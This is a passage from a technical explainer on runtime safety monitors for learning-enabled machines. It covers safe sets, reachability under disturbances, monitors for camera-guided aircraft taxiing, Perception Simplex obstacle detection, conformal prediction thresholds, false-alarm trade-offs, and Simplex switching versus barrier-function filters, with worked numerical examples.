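One common method looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and that the backup controller always reduces. Once this quantity is below a given level, it stays below it, so the states below that level form an invariant set. When polynomials describe the machine's motion, a program can search for such a function, although Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high. Another method divides the range of each quantity into steps and works out whether recovery is possible for every combination. With 100 steps per quantity, the standard model, which has two quantities, has 10,000 combinations, and the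 two aircraft in formation, which have eight, have 10¹⁶. Describing only the aircraft's relative position and speed would cut this to 10⁸, and much of the skill in this work is in finding such simplifications.

The sets that engineers find this way are often much smaller than they need to be. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring with friction, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. They find the function

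V(x) = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

and take the states where V is at most 1 as the safe set. On a graph of position against speed, these states form an ellipse inside the allowed square. The ellipse covers about 69 per cent of the square, but the same controller would in fact keep the weight within the rules from more than 90 per cent of it. A safeguard based on the ellipse would interfere in many states where nothing was wrong. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally: the methods that reliably produce a valid h often produce a small set, and this limits how well the machine can perform.

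### Simulating the recovery at each instant

The alternative is to check at each instant whether the backup controller could recover from the machine's current state. The monitor simulates the recovery over a fixed period, called the horizon, much faster than real time. The current state passes if every simulated state is within the rules and the last one is in the backup set. The backup set can be the fallback states or another small set that engineers already know to be invariant.

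The second condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose the car on the wet road is 30 metres from the wall, travelling at 15 m/s, and the monitor simulates only two seconds of braking. In that time the car covers 25.7 metres and hits nothing, but it is still moving at 9.9 m/s, and its total stopping distance is 42 metres. To give the right answer, the simulation would have to run for 5.3 seconds, until the car stopped.

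This method is attractive because it can start from a small backup set, which is easy to find. For a car, the set may be the states in which the car is stopped in a safe place. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains how the horizon then determines the size of the safe set. With a horizon of zero, the safe set is just the backup set. A longer horizon adds states from which the backup controller needs more time to reach the backup set. In the weight-on-a-spring example, Hobbs and colleagues use the ellipse as the backup set, and simulated recoveries show that many of the states around it are safe too.

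*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on safeguards for a research version of the F-16 fighter jet, defines the safe set as the states from which a prepared fail-safe manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within the rules and brings it into a backup set before the horizon ends.

Some fallback states, such as a circular flight path or a safe orbit, are infinitely thin sets, so the slightest disturbance moves the machine off them. Hobbs and colleagues recommend showing that the backup controller brings the machine back to the set, or finding a wider invariant region around it.

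Simulation is also easier to adjust when conditions change. If the road becomes wet, the monitor can use the new deceleration in its next simulation. Engineers who computed the safe set for dry roads would have to compute another one, or include grip as a variable from the start, which makes the calculation larger.

The main drawback is that the onboard computer has to finish a simulation before every decision. The forecasts also become less accurate as the horizon grows, because small errors in the starting state or the model have longer to build up. The result also applies to only one recovery maneuver. If the backup controller can only brake, the monitor will reject a state from which the car could easily have steered around the obstacle.

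A computer can calculate only a finite number of points along a recovery, and *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that checking those points is a looser test than checking the whole path. If the points were half a second apart, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s would cover 100 metres between them, and its recovery could pass through a radio mast without any point touching it. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes. Where it isn't, designers can use smaller steps, or tighten the rule so that a path that satisfies it at the calculated points must also satisfy the original rule between them.

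Designers often combine the two approaches. The more of the safe set they compute beforehand, the shorter the simulations need to be. Hobbs and colleagues expect simple machines to rely mostly on computing the set beforehand, and complex ones to rely increasingly on simulation.

### Wind, sensor error and model error

The calculations so far assume that the machine moves exactly as the model predicts and that its sensors are exact. Neither is true of a real machine, and a safe set derived from a wrong model may contain states from which recovery is impossible.

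*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of including such errors. Designers can treat them as a disturbance that stays within fixed limits or describe them with probabilities. The first gives the stronger result because the safe set holds for every disturbance within the limits.

In the standard model, suppose that a gust of wind can add or subtract up to 0.2 from the acceleration. At worst, full braking then slows the car at only 0.8, and the safe set for x₂ above 0 shrinks to

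−1.6x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

At a distance of 2, the highest safe speed falls from 2 to about 1.79. If the wind could push as hard as the brakes, no speed towards the wall would be safe.

A single simulation shows only one possible future, so a monitor that simulates recoveries must calculate the reachable set. This set contains every state the machine could be in after a given time, for any starting state consistent with the sensor readings and any disturbance within the limits. All of these states must satisfy the rules throughout the recovery and be in the backup set at the end. The backup set must also remain invariant under the same disturbances.

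The car at 15 m/s on a dry road shows how much caution this adds. Suppose the speed reading may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the delay may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and the deceleration anywhere from 5 to 7 m/s². The car then needs between 17.9 and 30.2 metres to stop. If the distance reading may also be wrong by a metre, the monitor has to trigger the brakes when the reading is 31.2 metres. With every quantity at its middle value, the car needs only 23.25 metres, so it will typically stop nearly eight metres short.

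For more complex machines, it is usually impossible to calculate the reachable set exactly, so programs calculate a simpler shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain it. For many systems, Hobbs and colleagues can find such a box with a single simulation that replaces each quantity in the original with two, its lower and upper limits. This is fast enough to repeat while the machine is running.

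The simpler shape also contains states the machine could never reach, and this excess can grow at every step. Suppose the possible states form a square on a graph, and each step of the machine's motion turns the square by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright square that contains the turned one has twice its area. If the program starts the next step from this larger square, the area doubles again, and after a full turn of eight steps it is 256 times too large. The monitor would then trigger a recovery because states the machine could not reach lay beyond a boundary.

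Programs can avoid much of this growth by using more elaborate shapes that record how the quantities depend on each other. But according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), errors still accumulate when the program repeatedly simplifies these shapes, and make the safeguard take over too early. Accurate calculations for nonlinear systems usually take too long to run on the machine itself, so engineers tend to do them in advance. On a small onboard computer, it is hard even to guarantee that the calculation will finish before the next decision is due.

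A buffer is a simpler form of protection. The designers compute a safe set and have the safeguard act at the edge of a slightly smaller one, which leaves a strip between the two to absorb small errors. Hobbs and colleagues add that the backup controller should steer the machine out of the strip and back into the smaller set, so that a series of small disturbances can't push it over the outer edge. A buffer of arbitrary width gives a much weaker guarantee than a reachable set, because nobody has shown that the strip is wide enough.

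All of these methods depend on the limits designers choose for the errors. A gust stronger than they allowed for can carry the machine out of the safe set, while very generous limits make the safeguard intervene unnecessarily. Engineers increasingly estimate the limits from data, but Schoellig and colleagues warn that one common statistical method gives overconfident results when engineers assume the wrong general form for the model.

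### Where the safeguard works, and where the machine must not go

A safe set is only useful where the monitor can detect its edge and the backup controller can do what the calculation assumes. Both can fail in conditions that the primary controller handles without trouble. Nagarajan and colleagues discuss this as "coverage" in their account of the draft second edition of the aviation standard ASTM F3269.

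The designers first list the conditions in which they want the primary controller to operate, using measures that suit the machine, such as speed or sensor range. Each combination of conditions is an operating point. Each point needs a recovery that can keep the system safe and a monitor that can detect the danger and trigger that recovery. If either is missing, the designers must develop it or bar the machine from operating at that point, however capable the primary controller is.

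UN Regulation No. 157 applies much the same idea to a car's sensors. The faster the manufacturer wants the car to drive itself, the farther ahead the sensors must detect an obstacle: at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 110 metres for 110 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. The regulation bases the values above 60 km/h on a deceleration of 5 m/s². With that deceleration and a delay of half a second, the stopping formula gives 109 metres at 110 km/h and 148 metres at 130 km/h, so the required ranges are only 1 to 2 metres longer than the stopping distances. At 60 km/h the formula gives 36 metres, which leaves a margin of 10 metres.

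The following table shows the coverage of an imaginary car of this type. Its sensors detect obstacles at 110 metres in clear weather and 40 metres in fog. It can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one, after a half-second delay.

| Conditions | Can the monitor detect the danger? | Does the recovery work? | Permitted operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dry motorway | Yes, at 110 m | Yes, at 5 m/s² | Up to 110 km/h |
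| Clear, wet motorway | Yes, at 110 m | Yes, at 3 m/s² | Up to 87 km/h |
| Foggy, wet motorway | Yes, at 40 m | Yes, at 3 m/s² | Up to 50 km/h |
| Mud over the sensors | No | Yes | None |
| Fault in the brakes | Yes, at 110 m | No | None |
| Town street | Not reliably, for pedestrians | Yes | None |

The manufacturer could extend the coverage by improving the monitor or the recovery. For example, to drive at 110 km/h on a wet motorway, the car would need sensors with a range of 171 metres or tyres with better grip. A better primary controller would not change any row of the table.

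Regulators now want a similar description of the operating conditions for fully driverless vehicles. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for such vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, explains that manufacturers must describe where the vehicle may drive, on what kinds of road, in what weather and light, and among what other traffic. This description corresponds to the first column of the table, and the manufacturer still has to show that each row has a monitor and a recovery.

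Barring a machine from certain conditions works only if it can recognise them. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to detect when conditions have reduced its sensor range and respond by slowing down, handing control back to the driver or keeping the automated driving system off. The car must also adapt its top speed to the available deceleration, which is harder to measure than sensor range because the car can detect little about the road's grip until the tyres are close to slipping.

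Conditions can also change from one row of the table to another faster than the machine can adjust. Suppose the imaginary car is driving at 87 km/h on a clear, wet motorway, as the table permits, and enters a bank of fog. Its sensor range drops from 110 metres to 40, but it still needs 109 metres to stop. Even at full braking, the car takes more than three seconds and about 65 metres to slow to 50 km/h, which is 25 metres farther than its sensors can reach. To prevent this, the designers would have to treat the fog bank as a danger that the car must detect from a distance, or lower the permitted speed whenever fog is likely.

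## Choosing what the monitor watches

A monitor can react only to what it measures. The elevator's governor needs to measure only speed. For a machine steered by a neural network, there are several signals to choose from, and they differ in which failures they reveal and how early.

Boeing's TaxiNet, a neural network for taxiing an aircraft by camera, makes a good test case. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

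In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a talk about work at the aerospace company Collins, Cofer (2020) lists four things a monitor can watch: the state of the whole aircraft, the network's outputs, its inputs and its internal activity.

### Position, outputs, images and confidence

Watching the state means measuring the aircraft's position by some means other than the network and comparing it with the edge of the runway. Like the governor, this monitor responds in the same way whether the network misread the image, the steering jammed, or a gust pushed the tail round. But it can't detect a problem until the aircraft starts to stray off course. At 5 m/s, with its nose 5 degrees off line, the aircraft drifts sideways at about 0.44 m/s and is 1.5 metres off the centreline after 3.4 seconds. The monitor also needs a second, trustworthy measurement of position, which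 some machines don't have.

A fault may show up slightly sooner in the network's outputs, before the wheels have turned. If two estimates a tenth of a second apart differ by three metres, the aircraft would have had to move sideways at 30 m/s, so at least one of them is wrong. This check misses plausible errors, such as an estimate that is consistently two metres out. A monitor can also check each steering command against the aircraft's position, but this is useless if the position comes from the same faulty estimate.

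A monitor can give the earliest warning by watching the inputs, because it can examine the camera image before the network's answer has any effect. Engineers usually test whether the image resembles the training data. One method trains a second network to compress each training image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from the list. This network rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of image much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image signals an unfamiliar input. Another method records the activity inside the main network for all the training images and measures how far the activity for a new image differs from that record.

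A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may raise the alarm over a new hangar beside the runway while the network still steers well, and it can miss a familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* therefore classifies images by their consequences. It uses a simulator to find the positions and headings from which the network would steer the aircraft into failure, and labels the images taken there as anomalous. A classifier trained on 240,000 labelled images then detects similar ones during operation and slows the aircraft. According to a published summary, this shrinks the set of failing states by about 7.5 percentage points, a modest gain. The classifier is also a learned component that nobody can fully verify.

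Many networks also attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that a monitor can use with almost no extra computation. The confidence comes from the same training as the answer, so a network can be wrong with a confidence of 0.99. Engineers can calibrate the number on test images, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, but the calibration holds only for images like those in the test. The number is least dependable on unfamiliar images, where it would be most useful to a monitor.

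In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose measuring confidence in the assumptions behind a design-time proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar. Engineers had proved, in a model, that it would neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. The proof assumed that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts and that errors in its learned perception stay within fixed limits. A strong current could violate the first assumption, and murky water could violate the second.

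In the proposal, a separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption still holds, and a logical formula combines these estimates into a lower bound on the probability that the mission is on track. The formula is needed because a broken assumption doesn't always matter. For instance, if the vehicle has detected no obstacle, it doesn't use the distance to one, so an error in measuring that distance is harmless. Ruchkin and colleagues had not yet tested the idea. Estimating the probabilities is the difficult part, because the assumptions refer to true distances, which the vehicle can measure only through its own sonar.

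The table compares the four signals for some events that might occur while an aircraft is taxiing.

| Event | Independent position | Network's outputs | Camera image | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun causes a wrong estimate | Alarm once the aircraft drifts | Alarm only if the estimates jump | Probable alarm at once | Unreliable |
| An ordinary image causes a wrong estimate | Alarm once the aircraft drifts | Alarm only if the estimates jump | No alarm | Unreliable |
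| The steering jams | Alarm once the aircraft drifts | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A new hangar appears, with no effect on steering | No alarm | No alarm | Probable false alarm | Possible false alarm |

Position is the best basis for a safeguard wherever the machine can measure it independently. The other signals provide earlier but weaker evidence.

### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace built its demonstration along these lines with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Collins describes the result as a run-time assurance architecture added to Boeing's taxiing platform. The learned component steered the aircraft using camera images, and the safeguard had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

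Three monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the network. The satellite monitor, which Collins preferred when it was available, calculated position by adding up the aircraft's GPS velocity over time. The vision monitor found the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over when there was no satellite signal or when the satellite monitor's error had grown larger than the vision monitor's. The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent estimate, and was used only when the other two were unavailable.

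This order of preference follows from the way errors build up. If the measured velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s, the position is wrong by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. If the measured acceleration is wrong by only 0.01 m/s², the error in position is

½ × 0.01 × t²,

which reaches 1.5 metres after about 17 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. An inertial monitor can therefore bridge a short gap but can't guide a whole taxi run. For the same reason, the vision monitor's estimate periodically reset the satellite monitor's position.

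A fourth monitor checked whether the current camera image resembled the network's training data. Collins used it to decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary intervention, while the position monitors kept running.

A selector continually picked the monitor with the highest estimated confidence and passed its reading to a contingency manager, which gave one of three orders: normal, slow or halt. The contingency manager based its orders on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked, using a database of runways and stored braking profiles. Software generated both components from formal specifications, along with a proof that the components met those specifications.

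The slow order reduced the number of unnecessary stops. An aircraft that brakes at 1 m/s² from 5 m/s, with its nose 5 degrees off line, rolls 12.5 metres and drifts 1.1 metres sideways before it stops. From 2.5 m/s, it rolls 3.1 metres and drifts 0.27 metres. Slowing down therefore moves the predicted stopping point closer to the centreline. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and lets the monitor's uncertainty shrink.

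To test the safeguard, Collins deliberately trained its networks badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 16:00, when the light comes from another direction. Another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at 12:00. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. In the second, they issued slow and halt orders based on the predicted cross-track error. The talk includes neither the number of runs nor the rate of unnecessary halts. The demonstration shows that the parts work together against one kind of defect, but it isn't enough to estimate reliability.

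DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes wider tests by Boeing, Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT, in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. In the live exercise, the safeguards detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, they stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA credits the teams jointly, so it's unclear how much the Collins monitors contributed.

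A monitor can also choose between learned components. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines a similar tracker with two trained networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline. The other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor checks requirements for the safety and performance of the whole system, the network's performance, the surroundings and known kinds of failure. If the active network doesn't meet the requirements, the monitor tries the other, and it switches to a conventional fallback only if neither meets them. This can keep the aircraft moving in conditions that would have stopped it with either network alone.

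Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are simpler to verify than the learned component. They can for an aircraft's position as it taxis along a centreline, because the runway doesn't move and its edges are on a map. But a monitor that relies on the map can't detect an obstacle on the runway.

### Monitors that have to find obstacles

A monitor that protects against collisions usually needs learned perception of its own, which leaves designers with what Bloomfield and Rushby describe as an unattractive choice. Engineers can verify a conventional monitor, but it reacts late and usually just brakes. A monitor with learned perception can react earlier and more gently, but it needs the same kind of evidence that nobody could supply for the primary controller.

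Designers can narrow the operating conditions until a simple monitor is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own track or on rails instead of sharing a road, and would then not need sophisticated perception. This is a good solution where it's possible, but it gives up much of what people want from a self-driving vehicle.

Another approach is to use different sensors. If a camera and a radar each missed one obstacle in 10,000, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the rates this way naive. Some scenes are hard for every sensor, and showing that the misses are unrelated would take as much testing as showing directly that the pair misses only one obstacle in 100 million. They still value different sensors as one layer of protection among several.

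The readings from several sensors also have to agree. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and back again, and never correctly predicted her path.

The third solution is simpler detection. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. The automated system failed to detect a truck in one crash, a white trailer in another and a roadside crash cushion in a third. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of her kept changing. A monitor that braked for any solid object in the way would not have needed to classify her.

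Bansal and colleagues separate what a car needs to drive well from what it needs to avoid a collision. The car has to recognise a cyclist and predict their path to overtake smoothly, but it can avoid hitting anything by staying out of the space that obstacles occupy, without identifying them. The monitor doesn't need to measure an obstacle's exact height either, as long as it can detect whether the car would fit underneath.

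Their monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A geometric algorithm removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into obstacles. The algorithm involves no training, and it takes 40 milliseconds on one processor core to handle a scan of 169,600 points. Because its steps are fixed, engineers can derive when it is certain to detect something. An obstacle of height y at distance x is within its reach if

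y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

With the invented values k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high within 40 metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop in that distance from 17.7 m/s, so its speed limit is 64 km/h. If the car must also stop for objects 30 centimetres high, which the monitor is certain to detect only within 20 metres, the limit falls to 43 km/h.

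Checking such a rule on real roads takes a lot of work. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which developed the rule, used 98,224 labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other obstacles. Some labels were wrong, and in 153 cases the labelled box was larger than the obstacle.

Perception Simplex has two main weaknesses. It protects only against hitting something ahead, but there are many other kinds of accident. A US study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. The monitor also can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked harmlessly to one side.

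### Letting the monitor use a learned output

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the unnecessary stops by giving the monitor one learned input, the lane boundaries. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

Safety standards normally forbid safeguards from depending on learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that such an output is acceptable if the function that produces it neither sends data to the learned obstacle detector nor receives data from it. They rule out shared earlier stages, such as a learned component that cleans up the image before detection, because one fault there could affect both the detector and the monitor meant to catch the detector's mistakes.

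The idea was tested in a driving simulator, in clear daylight, with one parked obstacle and no traffic. The learned driver's commands were recorded on an empty road and replayed with the obstacle present, to imitate a missed detection. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in the next lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
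|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safeguards stopped the car, which ended the run. Another part of the design sends the obstacle's position back to the learned planner, so the planner can steer around it before the monitor has to brake. The learned driver in these tests couldn't accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part in a different simulator with a different planner, where the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The team has not yet run the whole design in one vehicle, even in simulation.

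The results are clear evidence that lane information removes many unnecessary stops, but weaker evidence about safety, because every run used a simple scene that met the designers' assumptions. The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and every obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

The guarantee also covers only faults in obstacle detection, and assumes that the lane detector works correctly. Bansal and colleagues compare this with assuming that the brakes work, and point out that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. But suppose both the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector fail, and that a fault has an even chance of passing to any function that uses the faulty output. By their own formulas, the car then fails with a probability of 75 per cent without a monitor, 50 per cent with Perception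 Simplex and 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. In the tests, one network supplied both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain could plausibly corrupt both at once.

### A statistical limit on missed warnings

Some dangers can't be described by a simple geometric rule, so the monitor has to learn to recognize them from examples. A method called conformal prediction can then set the monitor's trigger threshold to limit the share of dangers it misses.

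Suppose engineers have records of 50 cases that ended in danger and can score each for how alarming it looked beforehand. They want to miss at most 10 per cent of future dangers. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and the monitor sounds an alarm for any score at or above it.

A new dangerous case arrives. If it is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 places in the order, from below all the old scores to above them all. The monitor misses it only if it falls into one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. In general, with N dangerous cases and a permitted miss rate of ε, the threshold is the score in place

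j = ε(N + 1), rounded down,

counting from the lowest. The chance of a miss is then at most j/(N + 1), which never exceeds ε.

The argument holds for scores of any quality and distribution. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. But a low permitted miss rate requires many dangerous examples. With 50 examples, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 1,000 takes 999 examples, and one in a million takes 999,999, so for rare dangers the examples almost have to come from simulation.

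*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to flight testing, where pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. In its simulated example, the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way for a second and then the other way for a second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor should warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before that happens.

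Researchers simulated an aircraft manoeuvre repeatedly, with different values for the aircraft's unknown characteristics, until they had 50 unsafe flights. A simple formula predicts the aircraft's condition a quarter of a second ahead from the three most recent readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart. The monitor compares this prediction with earlier examples and gives it a score, which indicates more danger the closer the prediction is to an unsafe example and the farther it is from a safe one. The threshold for the score is set by conformal prediction.

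Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times from different sets of simulated flights and tested it on 500 new ones. The share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor also gave fewer false alarms than all but one of the alternatives they tested. That one used a simpler score, the size of the predicted sideways acceleration, and also set its threshold by conformal prediction. Comparing each flight with earlier examples is therefore worth the extra effort mainly when nobody can write the danger as a formula, such as when judging it requires a long structural calculation or a pilot's opinion.

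The guarantee limits the share of unsafe flights that go without a timely warning, averaged over many flights and many sets of examples. It doesn't give the probability that a particular flight will be safe. It also assumes that the real aircraft is like one more random draw from the simulated ones, so it no longer holds if the simulator leaves out ice on the wings or the pilot flies a different manoeuvre. The quarter-second warning time is also a practical weakness, because a person takes about that long to press a button when a light comes on.

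Conformal prediction can also help when a monitor must rely on a learned estimate of position. Calibration turns the estimate into a set that contains the true position with a chosen probability, and the safeguard permits a command only if it would be safe from every position in the set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this idea to aircraft taxiing, dividing cross-track error into five bands and heading error into three. A blurred image might leave several bands possible, and the safeguard would then permit fewer commands.

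### False alarms and missed detections

A limit on missed detections puts no limit on false alarms. A monitor that sounded an alarm all the time would never miss anything.

False alarms easily outnumber real ones because real danger is rare. If an aircraft meets one real danger in every 100,000 hours of flight, and its monitor gives one false alarm in every 1,000 hours, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real danger. Even if the monitor never misses a danger, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms will be real, and pilots may come to ignore it or switch it off.

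One false alarm in 1,000 hours is already very good. A monitor that checks the aircraft ten times a second makes 36 million checks in that time, and only one of them can give a false alarm. If the monitor were right on 99.9 per cent of the checks made in safe conditions, and its errors were unrelated, it would give 36 false alarms an hour.

Moving the trigger threshold to reduce missed dangers increases false alarms, and vice versa. The next table extends the invented example to a million hours, in which there are ten real dangers. It assumes that every missed danger causes a crash, and that one false alarm in 10,000 does too, because an abrupt manoeuvre can put an aircraft in the way of another.

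| Trigger threshold | False alarms | Dangers missed | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Late | 100 | 3 | 3.0 |

The middle threshold is the safest of the three overall. The early threshold misses the fewest dangers and would be the safest if false alarms were harmless, but false alarms cause nearly all of its crashes.

An elevator door sensor reopens the doors when something interrupts its beam across the doorway. If the cause is a trailing scarf or dirt on the sensor, passengers lose only a few seconds, so designers can make the sensor very sensitive. But a door that keeps reopening puts the elevator out of use, so many elevators respond to repeated interruptions by sounding a buzzer and closing the doors slowly.

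An unnecessary halt on a runway is more serious, because it may leave the aircraft where another is about to land. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree before the safeguard acts, but then it won't act if either monitor misses the danger. If each independently misses 5 per cent of dangers, the pair misses nearly 10 per cent. The Collins slow order instead makes false alarms less disruptive, since an aircraft that slows down unnecessarily loses a little time but keeps moving along the runway.

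## Choosing the corrective action

When the monitor detects danger, the safeguard can either switch to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, or adjust the command, as a safety filter in the narrow sense does. The choice affects how roughly the machine behaves, how much computing it needs and what designers must know about it beforehand.

### Switching to a backup controller

Hobbs and colleagues write Simplex as a short procedure that the computer repeats at every check:

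1. Read the current state and the command the primary controller proposes.
2. Predict the state the machine would reach by the next check if it carried out that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, pass the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, apply the backup controller's command.

If the machine starts in the safe set, it never leaves. Step 3 ensures that an accepted command keeps it there, and a backup command keeps it there because the set is invariant under the backup controller. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the primary controller.

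The earlier wall simulation, with its start from rest at x₁ = −1.75 and ten checks a second, shows the procedure at work. Another tenth of a second of full acceleration (u = 1) would change the margin, h = −2x₁ − x₂², to

h − 0.4x₂ − 0.02,

and the monitor accepts the command only if this figure is at least zero.

| Time (s) | Position | Speed | Margin now | Margin after accelerating | Decision |
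|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1.03 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.12 | Accept |
| 1.3 | −0.905 | 1.3 | 0.12 | −0.42 | Brake |
| 2.3 | −0.105 | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | Brake |
| 2.4 | −0.08 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Accept |
| 2.5 | −0.055 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.12 | Brake |

The backup takes over at 1.3 seconds. If it kept control, it would stop the car 0.06 from the wall, as before. But the four steps don't require it to keep control, and at 2.4 seconds the car is moving slowly enough for the monitor to accept full acceleration again. The brakes come back on at 2.5 seconds, and by 2.8 seconds the car is at rest 0.01 from the wall. In exact arithmetic, it then rocks back and forth over that last hundredth indefinitely, alternating between full acceleration and full braking. This rapid switching, which engineers call chatter, never breaks the safety rule, but it would make the car unpleasant to ride in.

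The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has a misprint in its first example of a switching rule, which reverses the inequality. As printed, the backup takes over when h(x) ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number. The backup would then run deep inside the safe set, and the primary controller would be in command near the edge, where the danger is. The backup must engage when the margin is small, h(x) ≤ ε, as the surrounding text describes. The tutorial's next rule, which simulates recoveries, has the same error, but the step-by-step algorithms further on are correct.

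### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter solves a small optimisation problem at every check. Among all the commands the machine can carry out, it finds the one closest to the request:

minimise (u − u_requested)², subject to dh/dt + k·h ≥ 0.

This condition, which Zhao and colleagues built into their network, limits how fast the margin h may shrink. The simplest choice of α(h) is k·h. With that choice, if every command is right at the limit, the margin decays as e^(−kt) and never reaches zero. If every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition, engineers call h a control barrier function.

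For the car and the wall, the constraint is

−2x₂(1 + u) + k·h ≥ 0.

Suppose the car is at x₁ = −1 with a speed of 1, so that h = 1. With k = 1, the constraint becomes −2(1 + u) + 1 ≥ 0, which allows u up to −0.5, so the filter changes a request for full acceleration to half braking. With k = 4, the constraint allows u up to 1, so the filter leaves the same request unchanged.

Designers who choose a larger k therefore get a later and more abrupt intervention. If the car starts from rest at −1.75 and the filter acts continuously, the filter begins to reduce the acceleration after about 0.66 seconds with k = 1 and about 1.10 seconds with k = 4. Simplex intervened at 1.3 seconds.

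Some measures of safety don't work as h. The distance to the wall, −x₁, changes at the rate −x₂, which doesn't contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Including the square of the speed in h solves the problem here. For harder cases, researchers have developed higher-order barrier functions, which also account for how quickly the rate of change is changing.

The constraint also applies only to a single instant, but a computer holds each command until its next check. If the car is standing still 0.005 from the wall, no command changes the margin at that instant, so the filter allows full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the car hits the wall at a speed of 0.1. A filter that runs at intervals needs either a buffer or a constraint on the state at the next check, much like step 2 of Simplex.

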